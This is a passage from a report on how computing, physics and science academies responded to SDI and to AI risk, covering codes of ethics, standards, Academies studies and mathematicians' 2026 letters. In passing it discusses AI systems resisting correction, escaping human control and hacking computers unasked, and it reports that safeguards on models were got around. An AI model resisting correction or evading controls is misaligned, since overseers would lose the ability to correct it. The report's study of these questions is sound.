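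So the dispute was largely about how demanding the goal had to be. A defence that usually works may be worth having if the aim is to protect some missile silos, but it is not much use for making nuclear weapons obsolete. That was the president's stated goal, and Parnas judged the system by it.

ACM published all this without taking a side. Its magazine, Communications of the ACM, reported in a look back at ACM's early years that many people in computing thought sharing information was no longer enough and wanted ACM to play a more active part in government on issues including SDI.

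### The separate group

Some computer scientists had already set up their own organisation, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which grew out of a 1981 mailing list about nuclear war at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked on an earlier air-defence computer system. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes how CPSR modelled its chapters and much of its style on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that campaigned against nuclear war.

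CPSR's members opposed both SDI and the Pentagon's funding of AI research, mainly on technical grounds. They argued that nobody should build such systems because they were likely to contain software errors. Privately, they disagreed about whether to make this argument or simply say that the work was wrong. They could make the technical argument as experts, but unlike a moral argument, it would lose its force if somebody fixed the errors.

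A group like this can be blunt because people who disagree don't join, but for the same reason outsiders can learn little from its statements about the views of the whole profession. Because of CPSR's bluntness, a major computing conference refused it a booth, and some members lost opportunities in a field that depended on military money. When the Cold War ended, the group ran short of funds and turned to privacy and civil liberties, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. It dissolved in May 2013, according to Stanford Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility records*.

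### The physicists' study

The American Physical Society (APS) studied the weapons themselves. In November 1983, eight months after Reagan's speech, its Council authorised a study of lasers and particle beams because physicists disagreed about them so widely. The Pentagon welcomed the idea. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* quotes a letter from Richard DeLauer, then a senior defence official, who hoped the study would help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims".

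The 17-person group was hard to dismiss as opponents. Its co-chairs were Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel, who invented the carbon dioxide laser. Other members came from the Sandia and Air Force weapons laboratories and the US Military Academy. A separate review committee advised the Council on the study. Members had access to classified information, which made the study far better informed but meant that the government had to clear the text.

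The classification review took seven months. The group submitted what it considered an unclassified report in September 1986. In December SDIO replied that about half of it was classified, and the two sides went through it paragraph by paragraph. Lawyers and classification officials at several agencies then read it. In March 1987 Patel received a version with cuts that the group and its reviewers found unacceptable, and he negotiated some of the material back in. The APS released the report on 23 April 1987.

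The group found that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. The gaps were much larger for some types, as Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis showed in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*:

| Type of laser | Best result so far | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride | Above 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times |
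| Atomic iodine | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times |
| Excimer (pulsed ultraviolet) | About 10 kilojoules a pulse | At least 10,000 times |

They wrote that there was too little information to decide whether the weapons were possible, and that collecting enough for an informed decision would take a decade or more of intensive research, even in the best case. They added that improving missiles and decoys might be easier and cheaper for an attacker than improving beams would be for the defender.

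SDIO's response shows how an agency can handle an unwelcome report that it can't call incompetent. In *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), SDIO praised the technical chapters, said they raised basically no new issues, and promised to measure progress against them. But it attacked the summary, saying the body of the report contained no analysis to support the estimate of a decade or more. SDIO may have had a point, since such an estimate rests partly on judgment. However, it offered its own schedule only in a classified briefing, so the public couldn't compare the two.

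The harshest criticism was of a separate statement by the APS Council, which had declared that, given the gap between current technology and what an effective defence needed, SDI "should not be a controlling factor" in US security planning and arms control. SDIO replied that this clearly went beyond the study, and that several members of the study group had never seen the statement beforehand. The Council was entitled to a view on arms control and strategic stability, but it was relying on the authority of a study that had expressly left them out.

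The technical argument went on for months. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos challenged the report on ten points in Physics Today that November, and the co-chairs answered each one (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel). Gwynne observed in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that the report's reception outside the physics journals was political from the first day.

The physicists identified software as an issue but did not discuss it in detail, so the most thorough study that any society produced in that period did not settle the objection that Parnas considered decisive.

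### ACM's rules and principles for AI

ACM has written about AI in three main forms, each for different readers. Its code of ethics is for members. ACM's Council ordered an update of the 1992 version because computing had changed so much. The people revising it mentioned accountable algorithms as an idea that many would have found inconceivable in 1992 (Communications of the ACM). The Council adopted the new *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* in 2018.

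Under the Code, members should take extraordinary care to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed." This makes something close to Parnas's argument a professional duty, and developers of the largest AI models would find it demanding if they took it literally. ACM can do little to enforce the duty, because it can discipline its members but has no power over the companies that employ them.

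The second form consists of principles that ACM's policy committees write for governments and companies. The US committee issued seven on algorithms in 2017, and the US and European committees replaced them in 2022 with the nine in their joint statement. These include privacy, transparency, people's ability to contest a decision and limits on environmental damage. The principle on maintainability includes keeping records of tests, changes and errors throughout a system's life. None of the nine covers systems that resist correction.

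In June 2023 ACM's Technology Policy Council published principles for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The Council kept four ideas from the earlier work and added others on ownership, control of personal data, limits on use and correctability. To make systems easier to correct, it wanted public repositories where people could report errors. The principle on limits went further than anything the committees had written in 2022. Under it, no high-risk system should operate without safeguards that include a human in the loop, and without clear agreement among those concerned that its benefits will substantially outweigh its harms. A government that enforced that rule could stop a product from being released, though the Council did not say who would decide whether there was agreement.

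The third form is the TechBrief, a paper of a few pages for policymakers. A brief from early 2023 on safer algorithmic systems argued that perfect safety was impossible but that people could make these systems safer, above all by building a culture of safety in the organisations that create and run them. In 1984, the Council had reached nearly the same conclusion about computers in general.

ACM held an AI Leadership Summit in Atlanta from 30 August to 2 September 2026, with sessions on frontier AI and on "the rise of agentic systems", meaning AI that carries out tasks with little supervision (ACM). Like AAAI's online panels, a conference brings experts together without committing the society to their views.

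### IEEE's drafts on artificial general intelligence

IEEE came closer than ACM to adopting a text on loss of control, but dropped it. In 2016 it started a project on the ethics of autonomous systems, which produced two public drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design*, in December 2016 and December 2017. Both had a chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute led the chapter's committee. Both organisations exist largely because of concern about the risks of such systems.

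The committee warned that unexpected behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable and autonomous, and that it may be difficult to add safety to an advanced system later. It thought future AI could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions had. It advised research teams to put much more effort into safety as capabilities grew.

A notice in the drafts stated that these were the committee's opinions and not IEEE's position. The final 2019 edition has no AGI chapter. Its chapters cover subjects such as well-being, personal data, law and how to build human values into machines, and its general principles include transparency, accountability and awareness of misuse. The editors may have thought the AGI material too speculative, or harder to turn into something engineers could use. IEEE went on to write standards, which fits the second explanation.

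### What a standard settles

The 7000 series of IEEE standards grew out of the same project. IEEE 7001, approved in 2021, gives the vague idea of transparency a measurable definition. The working group, chaired by the roboticist Alan Winfield, listed five kinds of people who need to understand an autonomous system: users, the public, those who certify its safety, those who investigate accidents, and lawyers or other expert advisers. For each, it defined levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5.

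For users, level 1 requires basic information about how the system behaves, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, users can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. At level 5, the system continuously explains its behaviour, adapting to what the user needs. A hospital buying a care robot can require level 3 for nurses and a higher level for accident investigators, and an assessor can then check whether the robot meets those requirements.

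IEEE develops standards through open working groups, whose drafts go to a larger group of volunteers for a ballot. At least 75% of that group must return their ballots, and at least 75% of the votes for or against must be in favour. The working group has to respond to comments from people who vote no, and send unresolved objections and any substantial changes back to all the voters. A board then checks that the working group followed the rules. IEEE 7001 took about five years to develop.

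Position statements are quicker to produce than standards, but anyone who doubts the hazard can refuse to sign. Voters on IEEE 7001 only had to agree on what a well-made autonomous system should be able to explain, not on whether such systems were likely to cause a disaster. People with opposite views of AI risk can vote for the same text, so a standard is poor evidence of how worried engineers are. Standards can also gain force that statements don't, because buyers can write them into contracts and regulators can refer to them. Until somebody does so, companies are free to ignore them.

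### Is AI a problem of engineering quality?

ACM and IEEE mostly treat AI as a product that competent people should specify, test, document and repair. Critics say this misses the danger that worries many AI researchers most. A quality failure occurs when a system does not do what its designers specified, but in the loss of control that Conitzer and Russell described, the system meets a specification that is wrong. Error logs and the system's explanations help only if the explanations are true and people can still act on them. Quality standards also do not address whether a system should be built at all.

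But this is the two societies' area of expertise. Their members know a great deal about how software fails but have no special insight into geopolitics or the distant future. The APS Council was easiest to attack when it moved from lasers to arms control. IEEE's AGI chapter also shows how a society can end up lending its name to a few specialists whose views its members may not share.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but experts can stay within their competence and still reach definite conclusions. Parnas discussed only software quality, and he concluded that the country should not rely on the system at all. He could do that because he named a particular system, listed its requirements and explained why no available method could show that it met them. ACM's Code already contains a rule that would support a similar judgment about an AI model.

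Applying it would not be easy. Chatbots are tested in everyday use, which was never possible for missile defence, and their makers correct many faults after release. Loss of control may be the exception, because a company that discovered it after release might no longer be able to fix it.

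## The United States National Academies and joint statements by academies

The National Academies write mainly for the US government, which can regulate computer systems or fund research on them, whereas ACM and IEEE write mainly for the people who build them. Since late 2024 the Academies have published reports on what AI might do to jobs, biological security and computer security. None of these reports focused on loss of control of AI, but in 2024 the president of the National Academy of Sciences signed a short statement with seven other academies that treated it as a growing risk and called for strong safeguards.

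### What biological design tools could do in 2025

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, called for a study of how AI might help people make biological weapons or defend against them. The Defense Department sponsored the study. In June 2024, officials from the department, the National Security Council and the White House science office told the National Academies committee they wanted a balanced account of benefits and risks. The committee's report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, came out in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the order.

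The committee's fairly narrow task was to assess how much AI tools trained on biological data add to people's existing ability to design a harmful agent that spreads. One such tool is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The National Academies explained in the report's introduction that the study excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The committee saw no classified information, so it judged what the tools could do but not who might want to attack. It did extend its charge to cover local threats as well as epidemics.

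The AI tools could do less as the design task got harder. They could already design toxins, perhaps including some that screening of DNA orders would miss, but the committee thought the harm would probably stay local. They might predict a few features linked to how dangerous an existing pathogen is, but there was too little data, and the biology involved too many interactions to model well. No tool could design a virus from scratch. AI also helped little with physically making and testing an organism, though the committee expected automated laboratories to make that easier.

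The main limit was a lack of data. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures that researchers had worked out by experiment and put in a public database, but the committee knew of no dataset that could teach a model to design a new virus. It therefore treated new data as an early warning, and recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute develop an "if-then" strategy. For example, if researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the agencies should test whether AI models can design more virulent viruses. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, praised this strategy as more pragmatic than blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks.

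The same committee urged federal agencies to create more biological data for training AI and make it public, which is in some tension with its warnings. Some of the data that would help researchers make vaccines could presumably trigger those warnings, yet the committee suggested only that a risk-benefit assessment "may be useful".

The finding about viruses began to go out of date within months. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. The researchers started from a known virus, most of the designs failed, and none could infect people, so the committee may still have been right about pandemic agents. But one of its triggers for a weapons assessment was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus",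 and this was clearly a step toward that. The committee's if-then advice has held up better because it covered what agencies should do when the finding stopped being true.

The study's decision to leave out chatbots has held up less well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around the biological safeguards on its models. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm, but an official trying to judge how serious this was would get little help from the study.

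### Jobs and computer security

The study of AI and work that Congress had ordered followed up a 2017 report on information technology and the workforce. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon chaired the committee. In the National Academy of Sciences' summary, AI could enhance human labour and create valuable new work, but this was "not an inevitable outcome". Social Science Space's *NAS Report Examines Nexus of AI and Workplace* (2024) quoted the committee as saying it was "impossible" to predict exactly how AI would develop or how it would affect the economy and society. The committee wanted someone to track both.

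The Academies take on questions about a future that nobody can forecast. AI's effect on jobs is easier to study than loss of control, because a committee can at least start from employment statistics and the effects of earlier technologies.

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) is a rapid expert consultation, one of the Academies' faster formats, published on 24 June. A family fund paid for it through an initiative meant to give timely advice on emerging problems. The Academies said they undertook it because of growing interest in how quickly AI was raising the risks. Speed was probably essential, because a two-year committee study would have described models that were no longer in use.

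The three authors drew on published research, five outside experts and a discussion at the Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience. Five reviewers commented on a draft. The National Academies noted that the reviewers were not asked to endorse the conclusions and had not seen the final version, and that the authors were entirely responsible for it.

Bliss and colleagues expected AI to favour attackers at first. An attacker needs only one weakness, and AI can speed up finding it, writing code to exploit it and tricking people into helping. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate across teams and repair software without breaking anything, and this work is harder to speed up. Bliss told ASU News (*AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution*, 2026) that launching a sophisticated attack used to require a fairly sophisticated attacker.

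The authors also warned that AI's hacking abilities were advancing faster than anyone could measure them, and that there was no widely accepted way to evaluate them. They thought restricting access to the strongest models or limiting exports of AI chips might buy time, but that such limits would not last as the technology spread. With sustained investment, they expected defenders could eventually gain the advantage, because defenders can see their own networks and could use AI to check and repair them continuously.

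Like other rapid consultations, this one was not formal advice. But in the Academies' press release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, Galvin (2026) wrote that society's baseline cybersecurity "must rise" and attributed this to a consultation "from the National Academies". Most readers would take that as a recommendation from the institution, when it was the view of three experts.

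The National Academies' statement of task covered AI as a tool for attack, a tool for defence and a target, with people as the attackers in each case. Bliss and colleagues noted that generative AI has no clear guarantees about its behaviour and that errors by AI agents can spread through automated work. But they didn't examine the possibility of an AI system breaking into computers without anyone asking it to, which Anthropic's disclosures a month later made more pressing.

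### The summary of September 2026

The Academies published Kearney's summary of their AI work on 24 September 2026, the day after Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Kearney began with the worries about the newest models that had been "dominating headlines" and described the Academies as "at the forefront" of efforts to understand what advances in AI mean for researchers and society. Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said the Academies had played "a leading role in helping guide decision-makers" whenever a breakthrough technology emerged.

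That is a fair description of the biology study. It doesn't fit well with the alarm of that week, because Kearney announced no plan to fill the gap on loss of control.

The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* page, which collects news of their work from 2022 to mid-2026, covers medicine, weather forecasting, electricity, transport and schools, but includes no study of loss of control over AI. The closest items are a 2022 perspective on human control over "AI-infused systems", a 2025 feature on safer machine learning in high-stakes settings and an April 2026 event on securing AI systems. A news search on 6 December 2026 also found no such study, finished or planned, though it did not cover bills in Congress that might request one.

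The newest AI project found for this report is the Academies' standing committee on the use of AI in science. It will cover research integrity, reproducibility, authorship and peer review, according to the *Call for Experts* (2026) from COSSA, an association of social science societies. The Academies were looking for members two days before Kearney's summary appeared.

Who would have to ask for a study of loss of control, and who would pay? The three recent publications suggest several possibilities:

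| Subject | Who asked | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Congress, in the 2021 defence act | National Science Foundation |
| Life sciences | The White House, by executive order | Defense Department, Army Research Office and National Academy of Sciences |
| Cybersecurity | Apparently nobody outside the Academies | The Needleman family's fund |

The Academies wouldn't have to wait for the government, since the National Academy of Sciences helped fund the biology study with its own money and a private gift paid for the cybersecurity work. In 1974 an Academy committee asked biologists to hold off on some recombinant DNA experiments after scientists, not a government agency, had warned about the risks. The lack of a sponsor may explain why there is no full consensus study of loss of control, but not why there is no rapid consultation.

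### Joint statements by academies

The academies of the G7 countries, a group of seven large industrial democracies, write joint statements for the G7 leaders before each annual summit. The Royal Society of Canada's *G7 science academies present joint statements ahead of 2026 leaders’ summit* (2026) describes how expert groups prepare the texts and each academy reviews and approves them. The academies' leaders then sign. According to the Royal Society's *G-Science Academies meetings*, an academy can occasionally decline, so a signature is some evidence of the academy's support, though its members don't vote.

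The G7 science academies issued their first statement on AI and society in 2019, about managing AI's benefits and risks. The UK's academies published one in 2023. The second G7 statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024), went much further. The academies wrote that "formal safety guarantees will be required" before deployment as AI systems become more capable and "present greater risks to human control". They wanted independent bodies, ideally, to check the systems and monitor them afterwards. They also wanted regulators and democratic processes to set red lines, and developers to be required to demonstrate that their systems don't cross them.

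It is remarkable that eight academies signed a statement that puts the burden of proof on companies and cites loss of control as a reason. Marcia McNutt signed for the US National Academy of Sciences, so it is odd that Kearney left the statement out of his summary.

It is also very hard to know what the academies were asking for. In computing, a formal guarantee usually means a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, the kind of proof Parnas thought nobody could give for missile defence. Nobody can give one for a large language model either, so on that reading the academies wanted to block the release of any model above some unspecified level of capability. If "formal" only means official, a company could satisfy them with a certificate. The academies gave no estimate of how likely loss of control was and no argument for it, and they did not mention extinction. The point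 takes up part of one paragraph out of twelve in a statement that also covers copyright, energy use and education. In another paragraph, the academies call dealing with near-term risks critical to keeping people's trust.

The National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society took a milder tone at a June 2024 forum on AI in science. The US-UK Scientific Forum's *An inflection point for scientific research* explains that the meeting was not meant to reach conclusions. Its summary calls AI "ultimately a tool" whose value depends on how people apply it, a description that hardly allows for a system people can no longer correct.

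The G7 academies have not followed up on the 2024 demand. Their 2025 statements included one on advanced technology and data security, and their 2026 statements covered the Arctic, satellites and brain health (Royal Society's *G7 science academies release 2026 statements on addressing global challenges* (2026)). On 10 November 2026 the academies of the larger G20 group, led by the US academy, issued a statement on using advanced technology to prepare for disasters. The US academy will also host the G7 group in 2027 (National Academies' *Joint Science Academies Statements on Global Issues*). The host leads the work on the statements, so the US academy will have a good opportunity to explain what a formal safety guarantee is.

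The InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of academies, has said less about AI risk. The contents page of its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists work on wildfires, science education, sexual harassment and young doctors, but no AI programme. A web search in early December 2026 found no statement on AI risk by the network itself.

In 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven other academies from BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, joined five academies from partner countries in endorsing the BRICS Science Academies Forum's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development and Strengthening Global South Cooperation*. The statement covers materials and manufacturing, health care, climate, farming and disasters. The academies worried that a few countries and firms hold most AI capability, and they wanted regulation to respect each country's circumstances. They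 acknowledged that AI can be opaque, biased or badly suited to local populations, but did not mention loss of control.

That silence is weak evidence about what Chinese scientists think, because the forum's subject was sustainable development and every academy had to accept the text. It does suggest that a worldwide statement on loss of control would need more than the G7 academies repeating their own statement. The G20 group, which also includes the Chinese academy, would be a more natural place to try.

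### Sponsors, slowness and narrow questions

The complaints that sponsors choose the National Academies' questions and that the committees answer too late both have some merit. The biology committee studied specialised tools because its charge focused on them, while hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. The study of AI and work took years.

But the biology committee itself was not slow. It published nine months after the sponsors' briefing, and about half of the time between the executive order and publication had passed before that briefing. A government that wanted faster answers could save months by agreeing on the question and the funding sooner. The Academies can also work faster when they don't require a committee to agree, as in the cybersecurity consultation, though the result carries somewhat less authority.

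The better defence of the Academies is that governments can use the answers to narrow questions. The biology committee could tell two named agencies which datasets and models to watch for because its question was narrower than whether AI threatens humanity. A committee with that broader question might have split, or agreed only on generalities. The G7 academies addressed all of AI in four pages, and a regulator couldn't apply their bold demand for formal guarantees as written.

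This supports the way the Academies ask questions, but it doesn't justify leaving out loss of control. That topic can also be divided into narrow questions, such as which tests can detect a model that resists correction, and what a company should have to show before it releases a model that can act on its own for days. A committee could address these questions without agreeing on the probability of disaster. For example, it could borrow the if-then method and name the test results that should lead a company or regulator to stop a release.

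A committee on loss of control might find it harder to get evidence than to find a sponsor. It would probably need to see evidence on how the strongest models behave, and much of that belongs to the companies that make them. The biology committee worked from public sources and accepted that it could not assess the threat as a whole.

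## The Royal Society and the mathematicians' warnings of 2026

The Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, has joined other academies in two statements on the dangers of AI, one with three British academies in 2023 and the G7 statement of 2024. In September 2026 a group of its fellows, all mathematicians, asked it to make a blunter statement declaring the pace of AI development an emergency. Until that summer, the concerns mathematicians had raised publicly about AI were mostly about its effects on mathematics.

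### Four academies after Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Afterwards the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences issued *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which called for systems to reduce both the immediate effects of AI on people's lives and "the longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". Existential risk usually means extinction, or some other disaster from which humanity could never recover.

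The academies gave this danger half a sentence, with no definition, estimate or argument. They called the longer-term risks "important" but wrote that the near-term ones "must be addressed", because those risks could erode trust and slow the adoption of useful technology. They promised to champion safety standards and to supply experts to later summits. This was probably as much as four academies, with fellows in subjects from history to surgery, could approve in a hurry. But because they mentioned extinction at all, it is hard for the Royal Society to argue now that the subject is outside its remit.

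### Leiden in June

The mathematicians' first joint text of 2026 grew out of a 2025 workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. The drafters consulted an international group of researchers and published the text on 2 June, according to the London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* lists a Chinese news story about 16 drafters, and the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* describes a group from 15 universities.

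Most of the recommendations are about good working practice. Researchers should disclose the AI tools they use, take responsibility for the correctness of their results and cite earlier work properly. Professional bodies and funders should write policies on AI in publishing and peer review. For governments, the drafters discussed regulation, public investment in infrastructure and the use of expert advice to assess companies' claims.

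The drafters were scathing about those claims. They warned that companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, according to *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, an AFP story in The Star. They also thought that companies misleadingly used particular mathematical tasks to measure general reasoning. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the drafters, told AFP that the main laboratories were using mathematics to attract investors, and that it was "not healthy" to keep treating Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had just appeared in an OpenAI video, as the voice of the whole subject.

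Beyond mathematics, the drafters warned of warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage, and urged mathematicians to withdraw from harmful work if necessary. These dangers mostly come from how people use AI. Neither AFP nor the London Mathematical Society mentioned loss of control or extinction when describing the declaration. That fits the drafters' main complaint that companies exaggerate the power of their systems, since anyone who believes this has less reason to fear that the systems will escape human control.

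More than 150 professors backed the declaration at the start, and over 2,300 people had signed it by the time Leiden University reviewed the response. Ulrike Tillmann, vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, wrote an endorsement, though this doesn't by itself commit the union. Nature endorsed the declaration in an editorial. Some scientists objected that researchers should embrace the technology, and others thought the drafters had not gone far enough.

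The seventh recommendation looks more significant in hindsight. Collas (2026), a mathematician writing about the economics of AI in his field, quotes it as giving mathematicians a responsibility "to engage in public discourse" to explain results that people obtain with AI. By September many mathematicians were doing so, with a message very different from June's.

Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of dots in a pattern can be the same distance apart. Erdős thought that a regular grid was the best arrangement, but the model found less symmetric patterns with many more pairs. On 1 August OpenAI announced results on ten more problems. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026) reports that AI solved one of the biggest open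 problems in mathematics in early September, a week before the next joint text appeared. The June warning that companies overstated their systems' mathematical ability was out of date within about three months. The worries about credit and about proofs that people can't easily check had become more pressing.

### Twenty-five Fields medallists

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September 2026 after discussing it among themselves for a week. Tao (2026) posted it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He regretted having no time to consult as widely as the Leiden drafters had, but wrote that the signers thought the matter too urgent to wait.

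The medallists used "misalignment" to describe a gap between AI companies and mathematicians. In AI safety, the word normally means that an AI system pursues aims different from those people intended. Companies treat famous open problems as benchmarks and count how many their models have solved. Mathematicians value the problems because solving one usually takes a new idea, which colleagues then discuss and simplify until students can learn it. According to Yicai's Chinese summary, *25 Fields Medallists Jointly Warn* (2026), this can take decades or even centuries. The medallists feared that if companies mass-produced answers, they "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

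They also objected that companies announced results too hastily to write a proper paper, work out what was new in a proof or credit earlier researchers, which had led to serious disputes over attribution and plagiarism. They worried about training too, since students learn to do research by struggling with problems, even problems a machine could solve faster.

According to *AI That Benchmarks Mathematics Is a Serious Matter* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean report, the medallists described the trouble in mathematics as part of a larger misalignment that also affects other sciences, creative work and society, and said these areas would soon face similar problems. This warning was broader than anything in the Leiden coverage, but the harm they had in mind was still the loss of human skill and understanding.

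More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in a response on that site that the objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians' idea of a proof has changed before, and that some accepted proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person fully absorbs. Groups of mathematicians, he said, could learn to interpret what AI produces in the same way.

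Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, gave a different reason for not signing in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). The signers had called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Gowers thought mathematicians were spread along a spectrum. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, himself included, seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he didn't want to tell a large share of the profession that its temperament was wrong. He agreed there was a crisis, but he feared that mathematicians might become "bitterly divided" and stressed that he was not leading an opposing camp.

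Despite its prestigious backing, the text lost a natural supporter over a single claim about what mathematics is for. Consultation might have revealed the problem, but it would have taken some weeks.

### The letter to Paul Nurse

Five days later, on 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, the biologist Sir Paul Nurse. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* went beyond mathematics, expressing "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and its implications for humanity and civilisation. A covering note, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), was posted the same day so that other mathematicians could add their names.

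The mathematicians drew their evidence from their own work. They wrote that in three months the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone "from around the level of a strong student" to solving several open research questions. Luckhurst (2026) reported in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that the letter followed warnings by AI executives of a 10% chance that the technology would lead to human extinction within a decade.

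Green (2026), *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, is a guest post on Tao's blog by the Oxford mathematician Ben Green. It explains why mathematicians should repeat warnings that executives had already given. People tend to respond to such warnings by asking whether they have heard it all before, or whether the companies are hyping their products or protecting their interests. Green argued that mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of AI development is worrying, perhaps better than other scientists can, and that they should say so loudly.

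Mathematicians are well placed to judge what AI systems can do. Experts can check a solution to an open problem, and they know how hard the problem was because capable mathematicians had failed to solve it. A model also can't have copied an answer that nobody had found. Few other fields let outsiders test a system's abilities so cleanly without help from the company that built it.

The step from there to an emergency for humanity is harder to justify. The Leiden drafters had warned against using mathematical tasks to measure general reasoning, and the letter's argument relies on a similar inference. Its defenders can reply that the signers were pointing to the speed of improvement more than to any one ability, and that the hacking incidents companies disclosed in July had nothing to do with mathematics. That seems right, but it shows only that AI is becoming very capable very quickly. As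 mathematicians, the signers could judge that progress independently, but they had no special evidence on whether capable systems would act against people and had to take that part of the argument largely on trust. The 10% figure came from the executives themselves.

Still, the first half is useful because Conitzer and Russell's case for loss of control assumed machines more capable than people, and the mathematicians could report that this assumption was starting to look realistic in one demanding field.

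According to *Mathematicians Speak of an Extraordinary Threat from AI* (Kovalenko, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the British coverage, the signers wanted the Society to publicly recognise the situation as an emergency and to use its authority to convey that judgment to the government and the media. In that account, they didn't ask for a pause in AI development or for any particular law.

The signatories also disclaimed any conflict of interest, writing that "none of us have any significant involvement with AI companies." This answers the suspicion of hype, but it kept Tao, a corresponding fellow who supported the letter, from signing because he had worked with the industry on several projects. Significant involvement is also hard to define. Gowers had early access to some OpenAI models and free use of others but had never taken money from the company, and reasonable people could disagree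 about whether that counts. The National Academies face the same problem when they choose committee members.

Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026). Luckhurst reported that another 500 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by 19 November. The later signatures show that the worry was common among mathematicians, but the request depended on the first 42 signatories, because they were asking their own academy to act.

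### A conference instead of a declaration

On 29 October the Royal Society held a meeting called "Mathematics in the age of AI". About 300 people filled the room in London and another 700 took part online. Green organised it with Jonathan Keating, also of Oxford. Luckhurst doubted that a conference was what the 42 had in mind.

The Society published a summary on 16 November. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, quotes the Society's description of it. The speakers discussed AI in mathematical discovery, checking proofs, human understanding, publishing, recognition, research culture and young researchers, and the summary reflects "the range of views expressed". The Leiden drafters and the Fields medallists share these concerns, but the list doesn't include danger to humanity, the subject of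 the letter.

This doesn't show that the Society refused. The organisers may have planned the meeting before anyone wrote to Nurse, and a summary of many people's views isn't a reply to a request. News searches on 6 December 2026 found no formal answer from the Society, but they would have missed a private letter or a reply posted only on its website.

The address that the president, Paul Nurse, gives on Anniversary Day, around the end of November, was an obvious occasion for a statement on AI. Searches for this report didn't find the text, but the biologist Stephen Curry quoted several passages in an open letter to Nurse on 7 December, *The Musk-shaped holes in the Anniversary Day Address* (Curry, 2026). In those passages, Nurse committed the Society to ensuring "the responsible use of new technologies" but didn't mention AI. Curry chose them for another purpose, so Nurse may well have discussed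 AI elsewhere in the speech.

Nurse does speak publicly on some political issues. In his first interviews as president, he called British science fragile because of funding pressures and criticised the US administration's attacks on American science, according to the Royal Society's *New President speaks out on challenges to science* (2025). But a president giving his own opinion to the BBC commits the Society to much less than a formal declaration would. Nearly all the fellows presumably also agree on funding and academic freedom.

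### Who would be speaking?

A minister who dismisses a chief executive's warning about AI as marketing would find it harder to dismiss one from the Royal Society, which sells no AI models and elects fellows for their research. In the passages Curry quoted, Nurse based the Society's authority on its independence and the quality of its fellowship.

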